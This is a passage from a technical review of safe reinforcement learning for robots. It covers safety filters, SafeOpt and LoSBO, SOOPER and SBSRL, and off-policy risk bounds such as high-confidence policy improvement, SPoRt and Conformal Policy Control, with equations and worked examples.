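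This argument doesn't depend on the critic, so under the same condition, a certified sequence is safe at every step even if the critic is completely wrong. At worst, a bad critic chooses a certified sequence that does little for the task. In one test, drawing 32 sequences instead of eight lowered the success rate from 87% to 77%, because the critic was more likely to pick a sequence it had overrated when it had more to choose from.

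Moroncelli and Roveda calibrate q_j with recorded trials of the hazard. They find the largest forecast error in each trial, scaled to allow for some forecasts being harder than others. With 99 trials and ε = 0.05, they set the allowance from the 95th smallest of these errors. The errors in a new trial then exceed the allowance with a probability of at most 5%, as long as the new trial resembles the recorded ones and the hazard does not react to the robot. A person who steps aside for the robot would break the second condition. The overall guarantee is

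$$\mathbb{P}(\text{any violation})\le\varepsilon+\mathbb{P}(B),$$

where B is the event that the robot strays from its own predicted position by more than the remaining margin. For a certified sequence, this means an error greater than e. The calibration does not cover this error, so the 5% figure is not a bound on the total risk.

Moroncelli and Roveda kept the policy fixed in all their tests, but their proof does not depend on how the policy chose the sequence, so the calibration of the hazard forecasts would still hold after an online update. The robot's own prediction errors might change, however, since a new policy could move faster or in ways the model predicts badly.

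In simulated tests, a robot arm had to move a can while obeying limits that were not part of its policy's training. Without a filter, the policy broke these limits in up to 73.5% of trials. A barrier filter cut violations to at most 2.5% of trials, and the arm finished the task without a violation in 37% to 61% of trials, depending on the limit. Certifying and then selecting raised this success rate to between 70% and 89%, with violations in at most 0.5% of trials.

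A certified sequence can still lead to a dead end. When a forbidden zone blocked a wheeled robot's usual route, the method succeeded in 81% of trials, compared with 75% for a predictive filter with a 20-step horizon. Moroncelli and Roveda raised success to 99% by adding a check on whether the policy was likely to find more certified sequences later. On a quadrotor, a barrier filter that enforced only the no-fly zones always kept the vehicle out of them, but its corrections made the vehicle crash in 56% of trials.

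### Can a filter hide an unsafe policy?

A robot with a good filter may have a perfect safety record while its policy keeps proposing actions that would cause crashes. If engineers judge the policy by that record, they may relax the filter or reuse the policy without it. In quadrotor tests by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, some policies trained with a filter performed badly or broke the limits once it was turned off.

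Engineers can reduce this risk by logging the proposed and executed actions separately. Dyna-SAuR stores both, using the executed actions to train its model of the robot and the proposed ones to train the policy. These records also show how often the filter intervenes and how much it changes the actions. At 60 decisions a second, a policy that needs correcting in one of every 1,000 decisions still depends on its filter about every 17 seconds.

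Such a log can show problems that don't appear in the violation count. In one of Cao and colleagues' CartPole experiments, the robot had to reach a target 10 or 20 cm from where the safe controller steered it. With an abrupt switch, the rate of interventions fell at first but levelled off after about 20,000 steps, while the critic's errors rose sharply. With AutoSafe, the weight on the safe action kept falling as the policy learned.

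A falling intervention rate is reassuring only if the filter recognises the relevant hazards, because it does not intervene when it misses one. The log also covers only states that the filtered robot reached. After each override, the robot continues from a safer state than the policy would have reached alone, so engineers cannot tell from the log whether the policy would have recovered or crashed. To find out, they can replay the proposed action in a simulator and let the policy continue without the filter.

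## How can a robot widen the set of behaviours it knows to be safe?

A robot that never leaves a fixed safe set can improve only as far as that set allows. To widen the set, it has to infer from the behaviours it has tried that some untried ones are safe too. Early methods did this for a few controller settings, such as how sharply a car corrects its steering, and newer ones do it for whole neural-network policies. All these methods assume a limit on how much an untried behaviour can differ from familiar ones, and it is often unclear how an engineer could check that assumption.

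### From one safe setting to its neighbours

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known method for widening the set of controller settings a robot knows to be safe. Let x be a setting and f(x) its safety surplus, the amount by which the robot's performance exceeds the lowest acceptable level. A setting is safe if f(x) is at least zero, and the best setting has the highest f(x). The robot does not know f, but it can run a trial at x to get a noisy measurement of f(x). It starts with at least one setting that an engineer knows to be safe.

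SafeOpt models f with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which similar settings tend to have similar values. After each trial, the model gives every setting an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near tested settings and larger further away. These give a lower and an upper confidence bound:

$$\ell(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\,\sigma(x),\qquad u(x)=\mu(x)+\beta\,\sigma(x).$$

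If β is large enough, f stays between the two bounds at every setting throughout learning, with probability at least 1 − δ.

SafeOpt also assumes a slope limit L, which is the most that f can change when x changes by 1. A new setting x′ then counts as safe if some setting x in the safe set satisfies

$$\ell(x)-L\,|x-x'|\ge 0 .$$

Suppose the car has tested a steering gain of 1.0 and the lower bound on the surplus there is 0.4. If L = 1, the surplus cannot fall below zero within 0.4 of that gain, so every gain from 0.6 to 1.4 is safe. If L = 4, the surplus could fall four times as fast, so the car may only use gains from 0.9 to 1.1. Assuming too steep a slope slows the car's learning, while assuming L = 1 when the true slope is 4 may let the car try a gain of 1.4 even though every gain above 1.1 is unsafe.

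SafeOpt chooses its next trial from two groups of safe settings. Expanders could add new settings to the safe set if their true surplus were as high as its upper bound. Maximisers could still be the best setting, because their upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound found so far. SafeOpt tries the setting with the widest confidence interval across both groups.

In the example with L = 1, suppose the upper bound at a gain of 1.4 is 0.8. This gain is an expander, since a surplus of 0.8 would show that gains up to 2.2 are safe. If a trial there raises the lower bound to 0.3, the car can use gains up to 1.7. It can then run a trial near 1.7 and repeat the process.

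Sui and colleagues showed why expanders matter by comparing SafeOpt with a simpler method that tried only the most promising safe setting. On 100 random functions, the simpler method did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck because it did not test low-performing settings near the edge of the safe set, even when better settings lay beyond them.

The SafeOpt theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting and eventually finds a setting that performs within a chosen tolerance η of the best it can safely reach. The bound on the number of trials this takes grows with the number of reachable settings and at least quadruples when η is halved.

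### Why SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap

Suppose gains between 1.8 and 2.2 make the car swerve dangerously, but the best gain is 2.5. SafeOpt will never try 2.5, because it can't certify gains across the dangerous range. A gain of 1.7 is 0.1 below that range, so with L = 1 its surplus is at most 0.1, which is enough to certify gains up to 1.8 but no higher.

The same holds for any gap. If an unsafe setting z lies between a safe setting x and a target x′, then

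$$f(x)\le f(z)+L\,|x-z|<L\,|x-x'| ,$$

so the surplus at x is always too small to show that x′ is safe. Sui and colleagues therefore measure SafeOpt against the best reachable setting and not the best setting overall. When a controller has several settings, the robot may be able to go around the gap by changing two of them together, but only if a safe route exists.

*GoSafe* (2021) uses what happens during a trial, as well as the final score, to try to cross the gap. A bad setting usually takes some time to cause a failure, so the robot can start a trial on the far side with a backup controller ready. If it comes close to a state from which the backup might not recover, the backup takes over. If the trial finishes without the backup, the new setting joins the safe set and the robot can expand the set from there. GoSafeOpt adapts this approach to problems with more dimensions. With either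 method, the robot must know which states the backup can recover from, much as it must with a safety filter.

### The constant that nobody knows

SafeOpt's guarantee holds only if β is large enough. One modern formula for it is

$$\beta=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt v}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\tfrac1\delta\det\!\big(I+\tfrac1v K\big)\Big)} ,$$

where R limits the noise, v is the noise variance that the model assumes, and the matrix K records how similar the tested settings are to each other. B is an upper limit on the norm of f, a measure of its complexity that is larger for functions with higher peaks or more wiggles. Mathematicians call it the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm. It is a different quantity from the slope limit L.

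The formula in the original SafeOpt paper gives much wider intervals. The interval extends more than 300 standard deviations on each side of the estimate when δ = 0.01, there have been ten trials, and the term for how much the trials can reveal about f equals 1. A robot with bounds that wide would hardly ever find a new safe setting.

In practice, researchers chose a small constant instead. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) used β = 2 and dropped the slope limit, GoSafe used 3 and GoSafeOpt used 4. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues object that these substitutes void the guarantee. They note that such constants have worked well in real applications, but SafeOpt is meant for cases where even one violation is unacceptable, so researchers can't find a good value by trial and error.

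They tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with a norm of 10, generating 10,000 data sets for each. On average, the true function left the confidence interval somewhere in about 27% of the data sets, though this varied greatly between functions. They then ran SafeOpt itself 10,000 times on one function, and 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

Even when β is computed properly, the engineer still has to supply B, the upper limit on the norm. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found no way to derive this limit from the kind of knowledge engineers have. A guess that is too low makes the robot unsafe, and one that is far too high can stop it from exploring at all.

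Their repair, called LoSBO, takes the Gaussian process out of the safety check. If a trial at x gives a measured surplus y and the noise never exceeds E, a new setting x′ is safe whenever

$$y-E-L\,|x-x'|\ge 0 .$$

The true surplus at x is at least y − E, and it can fall by at most L|x − x′| between x and x′. For example, if the measured surplus is 0.5 and E = 0.1, the true surplus is at least 0.4, so the distances are the same as in the steering example. The Gaussian process only helps choose which safe setting to try next, so a poor value of β can waste trials but cannot make the robot unsafe. If L and E are correct, the guarantee holds with certainty, so it needs no δ.

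The table shows results for the same kind of random functions. Final performance is the chosen setting's surplus as a percentage of the highest possible surplus.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, computed β, B too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
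| SafeOpt, computed β, correct B (10) | 0% | 0% | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, computed β, B too high (20) | 0% | 0% | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0% | 0% | 0.02% | 90.90% |

Even the correct B kept SafeOpt from exploring in almost a third of runs. LoSBO avoided both problems, but Fiedler and colleagues had calculated its slope limit, L, from the true function and added 10%. An engineer cannot measure L through trials on a real robot, because those trials would already have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving it from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. There is also no proof that LoSBO will explore enough to find a good setting, and Fiedler and colleagues suspect it could fail to in unusual cases.

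SafeOpt and LoSBO also become impractical beyond about three settings, because they check every point on a grid. With 50 values per setting, three settings give 125,000 combinations and six give more than 15 billion. A variant of LoSBO avoids the grid and can handle somewhat more settings, but a neural-network policy may have thousands.

### From controller settings to whole policies

Methods that assess whole policies use a learned model of the robot's motion to estimate how safe a policy would be before it has ever run. The set of policies known to be safe grows as new data rule out some of the plausible models.

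ActSafe, which Yarden As and colleagues published in 2025, has two phases. In the first, the robot ignores reward and picks the safe policies from which it should learn most about its own motion. In the second, it uses what it has learned to earn as much reward as it safely can. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) had already split the search for controller settings into two similar phases.

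However, the robot may do its job badly throughout the first phase. A delivery robot might spend days testing how it skids in empty corners where it will never need to drive. ActSafe's theory covers the quality of the final policy, but Wendl and colleagues point out that it allows arbitrarily poor performance before then.

### SOOPER: explore until the safe baseline must take over

Wendl and colleagues designed their algorithm, SOOPER, to explore and earn reward at the same time. The robot follows its new policy for as long as it could still switch to a safe baseline policy π₀ and stay within its safety budget.

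To decide this, SOOPER needs a cautious estimate of what would happen after a handover. Finding the worst case among all plausible models is too hard to compute, so SOOPER simulates only the average model and adds a penalty for uncertainty:

$$\bar Q_c(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,a_t)+w\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big].$$

Here the robot takes action a in state s and then follows π₀. The symbol σ is the model's uncertainty about the next state, and w is a weight. If w is large enough, this estimate is at least as high as the cost under the worst plausible model.

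At every step, SOOPER takes this estimate for the action the new policy proposes, discounts it to the start of the trial, and adds the cost so far in the trial. If the total is below the budget, the robot takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline's action. Suppose the budget is 10 and the robot has already accumulated a cost of 6. If the predicted future cost after discounting is 3, the total is 9 and the new policy continues. If the prediction is 5, the total is 11 and the baseline takes over.

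This rule lets the robot go where the baseline never would. If the baseline alone uses 2 of a trial's budget of 10, the robot has 8 left for exploration. But the prediction is an average, so an unlucky trial can still exceed 10.

### Planning to avoid the handover

SOOPER trains its new policy inside the learned model. A simulated trial ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the baseline, and the policy then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the baseline would earn from that point. The policy therefore learns to avoid the handover only when it can find a safe way to earn more by itself, for example 7 where the baseline would earn 4.

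SOOPER's early endings turn a problem with a cost limit into an ordinary reward problem, so the method doesn't need a penalty weight that rises and falls with the cost. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high on two simulated tasks, a cart and pole and a race car, because the policy no longer had any signal that its choices would trigger the baseline on the real system.

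With the bonus for uncertain states, the planner's full objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\tilde r(s_t,a_t)+b\,\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\big)\Big],$$

where r̃ is the reward with the early endings included and b is the weight of the bonus. Besides helping to shrink the uncertainty penalty, the bonus leads the robot to places where the reward might turn out to be high. On the cart task, a small b left the robot with too little exploration, and a large one wasted reward on too much.

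### What SOOPER's theorems assume

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost of every trial during learning stays within budget. It assumes that the robot's true motion lies within the set of plausible models. The proof constructs that set using a known limit B on the norm of the motion function, so Fiedler and colleagues' objection applies here too. The theorem also assumes known slope limits for the motion, reward and cost.

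From every state, the baseline's expected future cost must also be no higher than that of the best policy that respects the budget. If the best policy drives fast between two tyres, the baseline must be at least as safe when it takes over there, even though it would never have driven there itself. A cautious policy that is reliable only on its usual route may fail this condition.

The theorem also calls for a very large penalty weight:

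$$w=\bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\frac{(1+\sqrt{D})\,\beta}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}} .$$

D is the number of state dimensions, σ_noise is the standard deviation of the random noise in the motion, and C̄ depends on the highest possible cost per step. With γ = 0.99, D = 7, β = 2 and C̄ = 1, the penalty adds about 72 to the predicted cost even if the model's uncertainty at every step is a thousandth of σ_noise. With a budget of 10, the robot would never run the new policy.

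The practical version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree, and engineers can adjust w. On the cart task, higher values of w kept it within budget more reliably but earned less reward.

The second theorem limits SOOPER's regret, which over N trials grows at most in proportion to

$$I^{7/2}\sqrt N ,$$

where I, the information gain, measures how much there is to learn about the robot's motion and itself grows with N. The average loss per trial is certain to shrink towards zero only if I grows more slowly than about the seventh root of N. The seventh root of ten million is 10, so the guarantee may say little about a realistic number of trials. It does, however, cover the reward that the robot earns while it learns, which ActSafe's theory does not.

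### SOOPER in simulation

Wendl and colleagues trained baselines in one version of a simulator and then let SOOPER continue learning in another with different physics. They used five tasks, including walking, driving and navigating among obstacles, and ran each method five times. They compared SOOPER with SAILR, which also relies on a backup policy, and with two standard CMDP methods that have no safety guarantee during learning. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget.

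Another test showed that a baseline can help a robot learn as well as keep it safe. The robot had to reach a goal half as wide as the one its baseline had trained on. Policies that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 trials. A policy that started from the baseline but used a simple braking routine as its backup stayed safe and improved, though more slowly than SOOPER.

SOOPER also stayed within budget when the team added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. The theory assumes a different kind of noise.

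### SBSRL: test the policy on every sampled model

In place of the uncertainty penalty, Vignola and colleagues test each policy on a random sample of M models. Their algorithm, SBSRL, accepts the policy only if

$$J_c(\pi,f_m)\le d-\Delta\quad\text{for every } m=1,\dots,M,$$

where f_m is one of the sampled models and Δ is a safety margin. With a budget of 10 and a margin of 1, a policy that costs 4, 7 and 9.5 in three models fails because of the last one. As data arrive, SBSRL trims each model to fit the current confidence bounds, so the models become more alike.

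The margin is needed because none of the samples will match the real robot exactly. If at least one of them predicts the robot's motion to within a tolerance τ, a sufficient margin for a trial of T steps is

$$\Delta=\tau\,\frac{\sqrt{D}\,T^2c_{\max}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}},$$

where c_max is the highest cost per step. With D = 4, T = 100 and c_max = 1, a margin of 1 requires τ to be no more than one 20,000th of σ_noise.

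To find such a close match with probability at least 1 − δ, the proof requires

$$M\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-D(B^2/2+\varphi(\tau))}\big)} .$$

The term φ(τ) grows as the tolerance shrinks. Even if φ(τ) were zero, a robot with four state dimensions (D = 4) would need about 9,000 models when B = 2 and δ = 0.05, and a robot with seven would need 3.6 million. Doubling B to 4 in the four-dimensional case raises the number to more than 200 trillion, so an engineer who is unsure of B cannot simply choose a high value.

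Vignola and colleagues used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments and five in their neural-network experiments. They describe the number in the proof as a worst case and found that far fewer models were enough in practice. That may well be true for their tasks, but the theorem does not certify policies run with fewer models than the proof requires. It does not apply to the neural-network version at all, since nothing ensures that one of the five networks is close to the real robot.

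### Exploration as a requirement

SBSRL does not give a bonus for uncertainty. It chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that pass the safety test and also visit enough uncertain states:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert\sigma(s_t,a_t)\rVert\Big]\ge e .$$

Suppose the threshold e is 5. If the policy with the highest predicted reward scores 6 for informativeness, the robot can choose it. If that policy scores 3, the robot has to choose a more informative one. Once no safe policy reaches the threshold, exploration ends and the robot selects the safe policy with the highest predicted reward.

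Vignola and colleagues prove that this happens after a finite number of trials and that the final policy is close to optimal. As with SafeOpt, the comparison includes only policies that the robot can reach safely, meaning that a continuous series of small changes leads there from its starting policy and every policy along the way is safe by some margin. If driving left and driving right around a tyre are both safe but every route in between hits it, the theorem may not cover the better side.

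The threshold in the proof is difficult to calculate, so the team chose it by experiment and kept it fixed. When they set it too high, no safe policy could meet it and exploration stopped early. With a very low threshold, the robot explored for longer and could earn less reward overall. A bad threshold should not affect safety, because the safety test is separate.

### SBSRL in simulation

The first experiments involved swinging a pendulum upright and doing the same with a pole attached to a cart. With 30 sampled models and five runs per task, SBSRL never exceeded its limit. A version that tested policies only on the average model exceeded the limit on both tasks. SBSRL also learned the pendulum task faster than ActSafe, which used its first three or five trials only to explore.

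These runs used a fast sampling method that the theorem does not cover, because it draws a new random prediction at every step and the theorem requires each sampled model to stay fixed throughout a trial. The team therefore compared it with two methods that do keep each model fixed. All three earned similar final rewards. On the pendulum, the fast method scored −185 and the others scored −190 and −196. On the cart task, all three scored about −275. The only violations came from the method that redraws its models after every trial. On the cart task, its worst trials exceeded the limit of 1.5 by an average of 0.025.

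Vignola and colleagues then tested the neural-network version on five harder tasks, including a humanoid and a four-legged robot. Each method had 25 runs, starting from five different sets of pre-trained models. SBSRL stayed within budget in every trial and earned more reward than the other safe methods, including SOOPER. MBPO, a similar method without added caution, went over budget on some tasks. On the cart task, using more than five networks left a wider safety margin but slightly lowered the reward.

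SBSRL's developers made the comparison with SOOPER, though four of them had also worked on SOOPER. Both methods began with models that were trained on recorded data and fitted the task fairly well, so the experiments provide little evidence about what would happen if a robot's first set of plausible models were wrong.

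## How can the risk of a new policy be bounded before it runs?

SOOPER and SBSRL evaluate a new policy with a learned model of the robot, and their guarantees fail if no model in their plausible set matches the real robot. The methods in this section do not need a learned model. They use trials already run with the safe baseline policy and the probability that each policy chooses a given action, which can be calculated exactly.

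### Reweighting old trials

Suppose the race car chooses once per trial between a wide and a tight route around the tyres. It takes the tight route 10% of the time under the baseline policy π₀ and 80% of the time under the new policy π. In 1,000 baseline trials, the car took the wide route 900 times and never collided, and took the tight route 100 times and collided twice.

The policy ratio π(a|s)/π₀(a|s) is 0.8/0.1 = 8 for the tight route and 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, for the wide one. If each trial is weighted by its ratio, the two collisions count as 16. Before the car has run the new policy, its estimated risk is therefore 1.6%, compared with 0.2% for the baseline.

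The same calculation works for a trial with many steps. The probability of a trial is the probability of its starting state, multiplied at each step by the probability of the action and the probability of the next state. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy, so everything else cancels in the comparison:

$$\frac{P_\pi(\text{trial})}{P_{\pi_0}(\text{trial})}=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t|s_t)}=w .$$

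Multiplying each trial's outcome by its weight w and averaging the results gives an unbiased estimate of the new policy's average outcome, provided the baseline could have chosen every action that the new policy might choose.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off, so *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a statistical test. The user chooses a minimum performance and a value of δ, and the probability that the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum is at most δ. For safety, an engineer can score each safe trial 1 and each unsafe trial 0. Performance is then the probability of a safe trial, and a minimum of 0.99 corresponds to a risk of an unsafe trial of at most 1%.

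The algorithm uses a fifth of the recorded trials to search for a promising candidate policy. It then reweights the rest to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's performance. If the bound reaches the required minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the robot keeps its old policy.

Splitting the trials matters because searching through many policies tends to select ones that look safe by luck. The reserved trials test only one candidate, so its chance of passing by luck stays at δ.

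### Why long trials are hard to reweight

The weight w is a product of T ratios, so it can vary enormously in long trials. Suppose each ratio is either 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability under the baseline. The average weight is then 1 for any length of trial, but over 600 steps a typical trial has a weight of about 0.05, while about one in 1,000 has a weight of roughly 100 or more. A few trials therefore dominate the estimate. By a common rule of thumb, 1,000 such trials contain about as much information as three trials of the new policy itself. With 20 steps per trial, they would contain about as much as 820.

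*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) also points to these rare, very large values as the reason why confidence intervals are hard to estimate. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the bound on artificial data with a similar distribution, allowing an error rate of 5%:

- A concentration inequality, which makes no false assumptions, produced no errors in 100,000 repetitions. It was therefore far more cautious than necessary.
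- A t-test, which assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, was too cautious with few samples and approached the 5% rate as the number grew.
- A bootstrap, which estimates the distribution of the average by resampling the data, stayed close to 5% throughout.

Only the concentration inequality gives a strict guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) found it too conservative in practice and used the t-test instead. In its experiments, removing the confidence requirement gave the best average performance but was very unsafe with small data sets.

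Thomas and colleagues tested their method on a small grid world, a simulated hill-climbing car, and a digital marketing problem with real data. They also ran the algorithm repeatedly, so that each accepted policy could supply data for the next. Thomas (2017) corrected the error rate for this repeated version in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*. The chance of accepting at least one bad policy in K updates is at most Kδ; the original paper gave 2δ. With δ = 0.05, that chance could be as high as 50% after ten updates.

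The idea of returning no solution became part of a more general framework. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (2019), introduced "Seldonian" algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's fiction. The user defines the undesirable behaviour and sets an acceptable probability of it, and the algorithm has to meet that requirement whatever data it receives. For a cost budget, the requirement is

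$$\mathbb{P}\big(J_c(\pi_{\text{new}})\le d\big)\ge 1-\delta .$$

The probability is over the datasets that the algorithm might have received. The algorithm must be able to decline to return a policy, because otherwise it could not meet this requirement when it has too little data. Seldonian ML, the project's website, lists insulin dosing and sepsis treatment among the applications. Stanford News (2019) reported that the group was not yet ready to test its diabetes algorithm on people.

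Newer methods use similar tests. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) replaces a driving policy only if the candidate's lower bound exceeds the current policy's estimated performance. That estimate has no safety margin, so if it is too low, a worse policy could pass. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) avoids this problem by calculating a lower bound on the difference in performance between the two policies. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time, as intended.

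### A limit on the policy ratio

High-confidence improvement can reject a policy after training it. *SPoRt* (Cloete, Vertovec and Abate, 2025) limits the policy ratio in advance, so every policy within the limit has a known bound on its risk.

If the ratio never exceeds ρ for any action in any state, no trial of T steps can have a weight above ρ^T. Each unsafe trial is then at most ρ^T times as likely under the new policy as under the baseline. Adding up the probabilities of all unsafe trials gives

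$$\mathbb{P}_\pi(\text{violation})\;\le\;\rho^{T}\,\mathbb{P}_{\pi_0}(\text{violation})\;\le\;\rho^{T}\varepsilon_0 ,$$

where ε₀ is an upper bound on the baseline's risk, which engineers can obtain from test trials. The proof works for any hazard and any way of training the new policy. It does require the starting conditions and the robot's physics to stay the same.

The bound is useful only for short trials. With a baseline risk of 0.69% and ρ = 1.05, the bound rises from about 1.8% at 20 steps to about 91% at 100 steps.

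The bound grows so quickly because it allows every action in every unsafe trial to become 5% more likely. No policy can make every action more likely, because its action probabilities must add up to 1. If every action in all trials became 5% more likely, the trials' probabilities would add up to 131 after 100 steps. The CPO bound, which limits an average difference between policies, was also too loose to be useful in the earlier example.

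### Projecting a policy onto the limit

To enforce the limit, SPoRt replaces the new policy's action distribution at every step with the closest one whose ratio stays below ρ. Cloete and colleagues call this projection. They assume that both policies draw actions from normal distributions. For a single action, such as a steering angle, let the baseline have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and let the projected policy have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The largest ratio over all possible angles is

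$$\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2(\sigma_0^2-\sigma^2)}\right),$$

provided that σ is smaller than σ₀. If σ were larger, the ratio would grow without limit for extreme angles. The projected policy must therefore be less random than the baseline. When there are several actions, such as steering and drive force, their factors multiply, so a large change in one leaves less room for the others. The calculation takes milliseconds, and the robot can use the baseline if it fails.

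The table shows how little change this permits. It assumes a baseline with a risk of 0.69% and a steering angle that varies randomly with a standard deviation of 10°.

| Ratio limit ρ | Largest change in average steering angle | Risk bound, 20 steps | Risk bound, 100 steps | Risk bound, 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 0.01° | 0.70% | 0.76% | 1.3% |
| 1.01 | 0.1° | 0.84% | 1.9% | over 100% |
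| 1.05 | 0.5° | 1.8% | 91% | over 100% |

For the race car, 600 steps is a ten-second drive. A baseline with more random steering would allow larger changes but might be less safe. A baseline that always picks the same action in a given state allows no change, because any other action would have an infinite ratio.

### SPoRt's bound and the observed violations

Cloete and colleagues tested SPoRt on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a goal within a time limit without entering a hazard. Missing the deadline also counted as a violation. About 10,000 baseline trials gave a risk bound of 0.9%, with δ set to one in ten million.

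The team kept T low in two ways. They had the robot make decisions a tenth as often as the simulator's default, which would also slow a real robot's reactions. They then cut the time limit from 100 steps to 21, since the average trial took about 14. A shorter limit reduces ρ^T but counts some slow successes as violations. They chose 21 because it allowed the largest ρ.

The experiment compared two policies meant to reach the goal faster. The first was trained without regard to the hazard, drove straight for the goal, and was projected only during testing. The second was trained with Projected PPO, a version of the PPO algorithm in which the robot runs only the projected policy during training. Each policy was tested in 1,000 trials at each value of ρ.

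The bound calculated in advance rose from 0.9% at ρ = 1 to 100% at about ρ = 1.25. Over the same range, the bound calculated from the test trials stayed near 2.5% for both policies, so the tests showed no sign of the rise in risk that the advance bound allowed for. The test bound was above 0.9% even at ρ = 1, where the robot was still running the baseline, because 1,000 trials support a weaker bound than 10,000.

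The improvement was small wherever the advance bound was useful. At ρ = 1.12, with a bound of about 10%, the average time to reach the goal fell from 14.0 steps to about 13.7. At ρ = 100, far beyond the range of the guarantee, the policy from Projected PPO took 12.0 steps and its test bound was still 2.5%. The other policy took 11.3 steps but had many more violations, and its average path crossed the hazard. The safe result at ρ = 100 therefore came more from training with the projection than from the limit itself.

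The baseline was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and several violations occurred during that training. A real robot would need a safer way to get a baseline, such as a simulator or a harness.

### Letting calibration data choose the limit

With SPoRt, the user works backwards from an acceptable bound to a value of ρ. In Conformal Policy Control, from Prinster and colleagues, the user states an acceptable risk ε, and data from the safe baseline determine how far the new policy may depart from it. The method combines the two policies by capping the new one:

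$$\pi_\rho(a|s)\;\propto\;\min\{\pi(a|s),\;\rho\,\pi_0(a|s)\}.$$

In the route example with ρ = 2, the cap lowers the tight route from 0.8 to 0.2 and leaves the wide route at 0.2. After rescaling, the car takes each route half the time. The tight route is then five times as likely as under the baseline, so the same ρ allows more change here than in SPoRt, where ρ limits the final ratio. The resulting policy ranges from the baseline when ρ is very small to the new policy when ρ is very large.

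The robot can use rejection sampling to avoid calculating the rescaled probabilities. It draws an action from the new policy, accepts it with probability min{1, ρπ₀(a|s)/π(a|s)}, and draws again if it rejects the action. Out of 100 draws in the example, about 80 are for the tight route, and the robot accepts a quarter of them. The other 20 or so are for the wide route, and it accepts them all. That leaves about 20 of each, as required. This takes extra computing time because the robot discards about 60 of the 100 draws.

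To choose ρ, the method reweights the calibration trials for each possible value. It also adds an allowance for the next trial, whose outcome nobody knows yet, by assuming the highest possible cost B and the largest possible weight w_max:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\,c_i+w_{\max}B}{\sum_i w_i+w_{\max}}\le\varepsilon .$$

Here c_i is the cost of calibration trial i. In the example, a collision has a cost of 1, and the weights of the 1,000 trials add up to 1,000. At ρ = 2, the two collisions have a combined weight of 10 and w_max is 5, so the left-hand side is 15/1,005, or about 1.5%. At ρ = 1, the car takes the tight route a third of the time and the left-hand side is just under 1%. Of these two values, a user who accepts a risk of 1% therefore gets ρ = 1.

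### Why the search starts from the safe end

In this example, the estimated risk rises steadily with ρ. Standard conformal risk control relies on this pattern, which lets it start from the boldest setting and stop at the first one that passes. With many possible actions and noisy data, the estimates may instead go up and down as ρ increases.

Suppose the estimated risks at ρ = 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 0.8%, 1.3%, 0.9% and 2.4%, and the user accepts at most 1%. A search that started with the boldest policy, ρ = 8, would stop at ρ = 4, whose estimate may be low only by luck. Conformal Policy Control starts with the most cautious policy and accepts a bolder one only if every more cautious one also passed. It therefore stops when ρ = 2 fails and uses ρ = 1. If ρ = 4 really is safe, the robot loses the benefit of using it.

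The guarantee also depends on how much the choice of ρ would change if a different trial replaced one of the calibration trials. If ν limits the average relative change, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}]\le\varepsilon+\max(\varepsilon,\,B-\varepsilon)\,\nu .$$

With ε = 1%, B = 1 and ν = 0.5%, the expected cost is at most about 1.5%. This expectation is an average over possible sets of calibration data as well as over trials. The bound has no δ, so we can't tell from it how often an unlucky set would lead to a policy with much higher risk. The theorem also assumes exact weights. After several updates these take too long to compute, so the team approximated them and estimated w_max from samples.

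### Three applications, none of them a robot

Prinster and colleagues first applied their method to medical question answering. They removed doubtful claims from a language model's answers and kept the share of false claims among the rest at or below the chosen level. This tested their extension of conformal risk control to losses that can go up and down, but it did not involve a change of policy.

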